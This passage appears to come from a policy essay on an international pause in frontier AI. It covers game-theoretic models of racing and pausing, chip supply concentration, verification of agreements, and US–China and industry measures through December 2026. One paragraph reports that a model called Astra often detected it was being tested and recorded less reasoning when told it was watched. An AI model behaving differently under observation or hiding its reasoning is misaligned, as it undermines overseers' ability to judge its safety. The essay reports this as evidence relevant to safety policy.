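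An AI regulator might also be hard to confine to AI. Hanson argues that no clear line separates AI from other software, and that as powerful systems became cheaper, the regulator would need to monitor more and more ordinary computers. International agencies do sometimes take on new tasks. In 2016, for example, the members of the Montreal Protocol extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do little harm to the ozone layer. They did so by agreement, however, and the treaty has not given anyone control over chemistry in general. Almost every industry uses computers, so an AI regulator that expanded in the same way could do more damage.

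How much of this risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous AI is. Barnett agreed that even a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe. He thought the evidence was far from showing one, partly because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. That is less reassuring now because, according to Rodriguez, Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. These findings make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of safety, though they do not show that Astra meant harm.

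Bostrom worries that governments will wait too long for such evidence, because treaties and monitoring systems take years to build. He considers building surveillance systems in advance and leaving them largely unused, though he admits that their existence alone would make oppression more likely. Hanson had already objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that nobody had presented data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more harm, and that planning around extreme cases can produce bad policy.

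Writers also disagree about whether AI development would resume after a halt. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, replies that progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding.

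This last fear is hard to reconcile with Barnett's. If AI is so profitable that only a police state could keep people from building it, investors should return as soon as the law allows. If instead a pause of a few years could scare them away for decades, a long halt might need much less force than Barnett thinks.

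## How many states would have to agree on AI, and how long an agreement could hold

An agreement to pause AI for a few years would have to bind only the states that could otherwise build frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems of the day. In 2026, very few states can do so.

### The states that could build frontier AI

American and Chinese companies make the leading models. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the United States and China the primary actors in AI development and thinks each could bring its allies into an agreement. He is not the Barnett who wrote about an indefinite pause.

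Other countries mainly lack computing power. According to Peter Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, and American data centres hold most of the world's supply. Only a few companies can produce those chips or the equipment to make them.

| Stage | Main companies | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Huawei | United States, China |
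| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan, with some production in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |

China makes AI chips without EUV machines, but they are less advanced.

Two states would have to agree to stop building frontier AI. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could make it very hard for anyone else to start, because nobody could quickly replace what they supply. At a guess, a dozen states, including Britain, France and Japan, have the engineers and money to build frontier AI within five years if they could buy enough chips. If each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of banning the technology, the chance of all of them banning it would be 90 per cent for two states and 54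 per cent for twelve.

Followers are also close behind. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that the second-placed country is four to eight months behind the leader and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains that catching up takes longer than the lead because a follower learns partly by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes. The group's figures are judgements rather than measurements, but even if catching up took two years, a leader who stopped alone would feel the consequences much sooner than early modern rulers did. Prussia, for example, adopted the ribbon loom eighty-two years after Basel.

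### When a pause would serve a state's own interest

Whether each state does best by racing, whatever its rival does, depends on how much governments fear losing control of superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show this with a simple game in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Critics of a moratorium often assume that racing is the best choice in every case.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which makes it slower than one that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system and ruins both countries, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing control is worth −C. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.

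A state keeps to a joint pause if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and it pauses even while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B measures how much racing improves a state's chances. B is 1.5 when the more capable state usually wins and 0.75 when the outcome is more uncertain. The table applies these formulas to a few cases.

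| Case | Keeps a joint pause if C is at least | Pauses even if the rival races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, loser gets nothing, outcome more uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Any value | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

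Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds". The equal rivals in the first row both race if C is 1 (Preemption). If C is 5, both racing and both pausing are stable, so the result depends on what each state expects of the other (Trust). If C is 10, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). The fourth world, Subversion, requires a clear leader. In the last two rows, if C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

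A government that thinks losing control could mean human extinction would probably set C well above 10, and in this model it should pause even if its rival does not. Governments that keep racing must therefore think the danger is smaller or less likely, or care about things the model leaves out, such as the next election.

The model also makes pausing look more attractive than a long halt would be, because it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, without any risk. A state would keep to the pause only if C were at least 2.3, compared with 1.6 in the first row, if neither state got superintelligence during a joint pause, a state that cheated were certain to get it, and each state valued the present situation half as much as winning. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more states would narrow the conditions for a pause.

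They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite opinion polls, the declaration that twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. The trend is less clear than they suggest, because their list includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in 2025. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, Trump does not fear that AI could escape control and says its development cannot be held back. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

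### What one state can promise alone

A leader could make a pause more attractive to both sides by lowering W, making defeat less frightening. In the first two rows of the table, letting the loser keep 30 per cent of the prize halves the value of C at which equal rivals would keep a joint pause.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might demonstrate restraint, which here means deciding not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, rather than deciding not to build it. Patell and Guest worry that a rival that expects the United States to gain overwhelming power might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

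The American government could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that it would lose support at home and abroad if it broke its word. But a government with overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, so a loss of support that looks serious today might not deter it later. Its leaders or their aims could also change, which would make even a sincere promise unreliable.

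Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to attack its rivals in this way. They think it would be hard to reassure rivals if everyone were certain that America was about to gain such power. It would be easier if rivals were unsure, as they are now, because a modest promise might be enough to stop them from going to war.

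Reassurance could make an agreement easier to reach, but it would not stop AI development alone. A rival that felt safe from attack might still want AI for its economy, and a leading state that had reassured everyone might feel freer to carry on.

### What an agreement would have to control

Peter Barnett describes an agreement that governments could use to stop dangerous training while keeping the AI systems they already have. It would:

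- prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computing;
- move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres;
- track newly made chips so that only those centres receive them;
- restrict research that would let people train powerful models with less computing;
- let states check one another's compliance.

He argues that governments would have to act before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, because a finished model is harder to control than its training. The files for the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted, so governments would have to watch even small groups of chips indefinitely.

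Peter Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could automate AI research, even if it could do little harm by itself. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, as Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work openly. By 2035, however, both countries would already have models that Barnett thinks nobody should train. An agreement that began earlier would be easier to enforce, but governments would have to accept it while the danger was less obvious.

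He lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Six, such as the spread of untracked chips, would be difficult to reverse. The other four, including a refusal to allow inspections, are political or technical problems that governments could fix later.

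Better training methods could undermine an agreement on AI fastest. Estimates suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a model takes 100,000 chips today. At the slowest estimated rate, 100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same amount of time a little over six years from now. At the fastest, this would be possible in about twenty months.

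He therefore wants limits on research as well as chips. Governments could interview the fairly small number of researchers able to advance the field, and might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. The approach would fail if researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate, or if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Inspections would be intrusive, especially at military data centres. The Americans and Soviets accepted inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, so states might accept these too. Peter Barnett suggests that if monitoring equipment proved unreliable, states could switch off their chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm that they were off. But states would lose the benefits of existing AI too, and many governments would probably prefer the risk of leaving the chips on.

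He admits that nobody can say when control becomes impossible, and concludes that governments should start tracking chips and developing monitoring methods now. This is a reasonable precaution even for a government that doubts it will ever want a halt, provided the tracking costs little and is not used to watch ordinary computer users.

### How long a country would have to respond

An agreement can deter cheating only if the other side can detect it and respond in time. Gan models this as a game between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind.

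Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their systems but continue safety research. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. If one country cheats and its rival does not respond, the cheater receives 3.2 and the rival 0.6. If the rival catches the cheating in time, it resumes development, and both receive 1. Gan chose these values to illustrate the argument and does not claim that they describe real governments.

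Suppose that inspectors would catch a cheat in time with probability p. Cheating is then worth

1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 3.2 − 2.2p

Cheating is no better than complying once the chance of detection, p, reaches about 32 per cent. At the start of the pause, the follower would need twelve months to overtake the leader, so inspectors have that long to detect cheating. Monitoring good enough for this reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 in the example, much less than the 1.5 that each gains from cooperating.

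Inspectors have less time to catch a cheater as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips and can overtake the leader sooner. The inspectors have to work faster to have the same chance of catching it, which costs more.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to overtake | Cost of monitoring to each country | Value of cooperating after that cost |
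|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperating and racing become equally valuable to each country after 18.9 months, when the follower needs 6.9 months to overtake the leader. By month 24, cooperating is worth less than the payoff of 1 that each country would get from racing, so neither would agree to continue, although the pause in Plan A is supposed to last 60 months.

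In the example, halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to at least 31.8 months. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend it to 25.5 months, because cooperation would be safer and so worth more. Governments could also stop adding chips that a cheat could use, which would fit Peter Barnett's plan. The follower's catch-up time would then stay at twelve months instead of shrinking, which would remove this particular limit on how long the agreement could last.

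An agreement is harder to keep between evenly matched rivals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could overtake the leader in 4.4 months. From the start, monitoring would then cost more than cooperation was worth, unless the cost of monitoring fell. America's advantage in chips may therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even though it gives China a reason to resent the terms.

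A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make a calculating government comply. It would not reassure anyone who fears that a single breach could be disastrous, because a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent, the countries would need six times as much monitoring at the start. Each would then pay about 5.2 to gain 1.5, so they would not agree unless monitoring became more than two-thirds cheaper.

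The threat to resume development also has to be believable. A high risk of catastrophe gives countries a reason to pause, but it can also make them unwilling to carry out the threat. In the example, a country would rather race than let a cheater win. But in the AI Futures Project's scenario, which supplies many of the model's numbers, unrestrained development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that at this level of risk, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even if it caught the follower cheating, so the threat would not deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.4.

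Gan estimates that a two-year joint pause would lower the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. This assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced level somehow ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 79 per cent. The model's dates are equally sensitive to its assumptions, so it is better evidence that an agreement can weaken while both sides comply than that one would last nineteen months.

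### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

No government had agreed to limit frontier AI in any of these ways. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it the AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying the dialogue's purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

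Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his warning that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. A hotline and shared testing methods could help each country understand what the other is doing, but Peter Barnett wants governments to exchange much more information, including the locations of major data centres.

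Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. Days earlier, Washington had stepped up efforts to keep advanced chip technology from China, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a friendly summit with no major breakthrough.

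In the United States, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, signed an accord with Trump on 29 September, promising internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. The White House issued an executive order at the same time, but the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

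In October, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI and keep America in the lead. Its members met the six companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines will make it easier to see whether the companies do what they agreed to, but the accord does not limit what they may train.

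Some companies have gone further on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies, including his own, to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, though smaller research projects continued. He said voluntary steps were not enough and only a law could make every company comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

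OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), the company also said it had lost ground to competitors by pausing work on its strongest models in September. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the complaint is what one would expect if the argument about rivalry is right.

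Critics suspect another motive, and Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports their concern that a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as others were trying to catch up. Mokyr's example of American meatpackers, who used safety laws against competitors in the 1890s, is a reason to take this concern seriously. But a rule can help the companies that asked for it and still reduce a real danger, so the concern is a better argument for designing the rules carefully than for having none.

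| Measure | What it requires | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks and warnings of serious incidents | A political promise, with no penalty announced |
| Shenzhen understanding | Humans involved in military decisions | A political promise, described differently by each side |
| White House accord | Company controls, auditors and board committees | No, it is voluntary |
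| Anthropic's delay | No main training run before January | No, the company can change its mind |
| US chip export controls | No sales of certain advanced chips to China | Yes, American law binds the sellers |

The one measure here with clear legal force is meant to keep a rival behind, not to restrain both countries.

### How far concentrated supply changes the comparison with Europe

Hoffmann's smuggled ribbon loom spread because people could copy it. Someone who smuggles an advanced AI chip can't easily make more, because that takes a factory that costs billions and machines from a single Dutch company. Researchers can still leave a country that bans their work, but they cannot train a frontier model unless their new country has the chips. For now, the need for these chips greatly weakens the argument that some state will always provide a refuge.

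The concentration of chips reduces the number of governments that must agree, but it doesn't give them a reason to trust each other. It does much less to weaken the argument about what rivals gain, because two competing states were enough to discipline rulers in Karayalcin's model, and two are enough for an AI race.

Concentrated factories also offer little protection once someone has stolen or published a finished model, because people can copy it even more easily than a loom.

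Chip manufacturing may stay concentrated for a long time, since new processes have historically taken decades to mature. But American export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which outsiders would find harder to monitor. The controls may also gain less time than their supporters hope. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate at which it copies the leader adds 2.9 months. Protecting research secrets would therefore gain more time, without pushing China to replace foreign chips.

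The concentration of chipmaking in a few factories could stop being useful for control before it ends. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then by 2035, when the pause in Plan A begins, someone could train a model as capable as today's with about five chips instead of 100,000. Tracking the factories' output would not prevent that, since people would already own far more chips than they needed. Controlling chips could probably keep newcomers out for several years, and for longer only if governments also slowed the research that reduces the computing needed.
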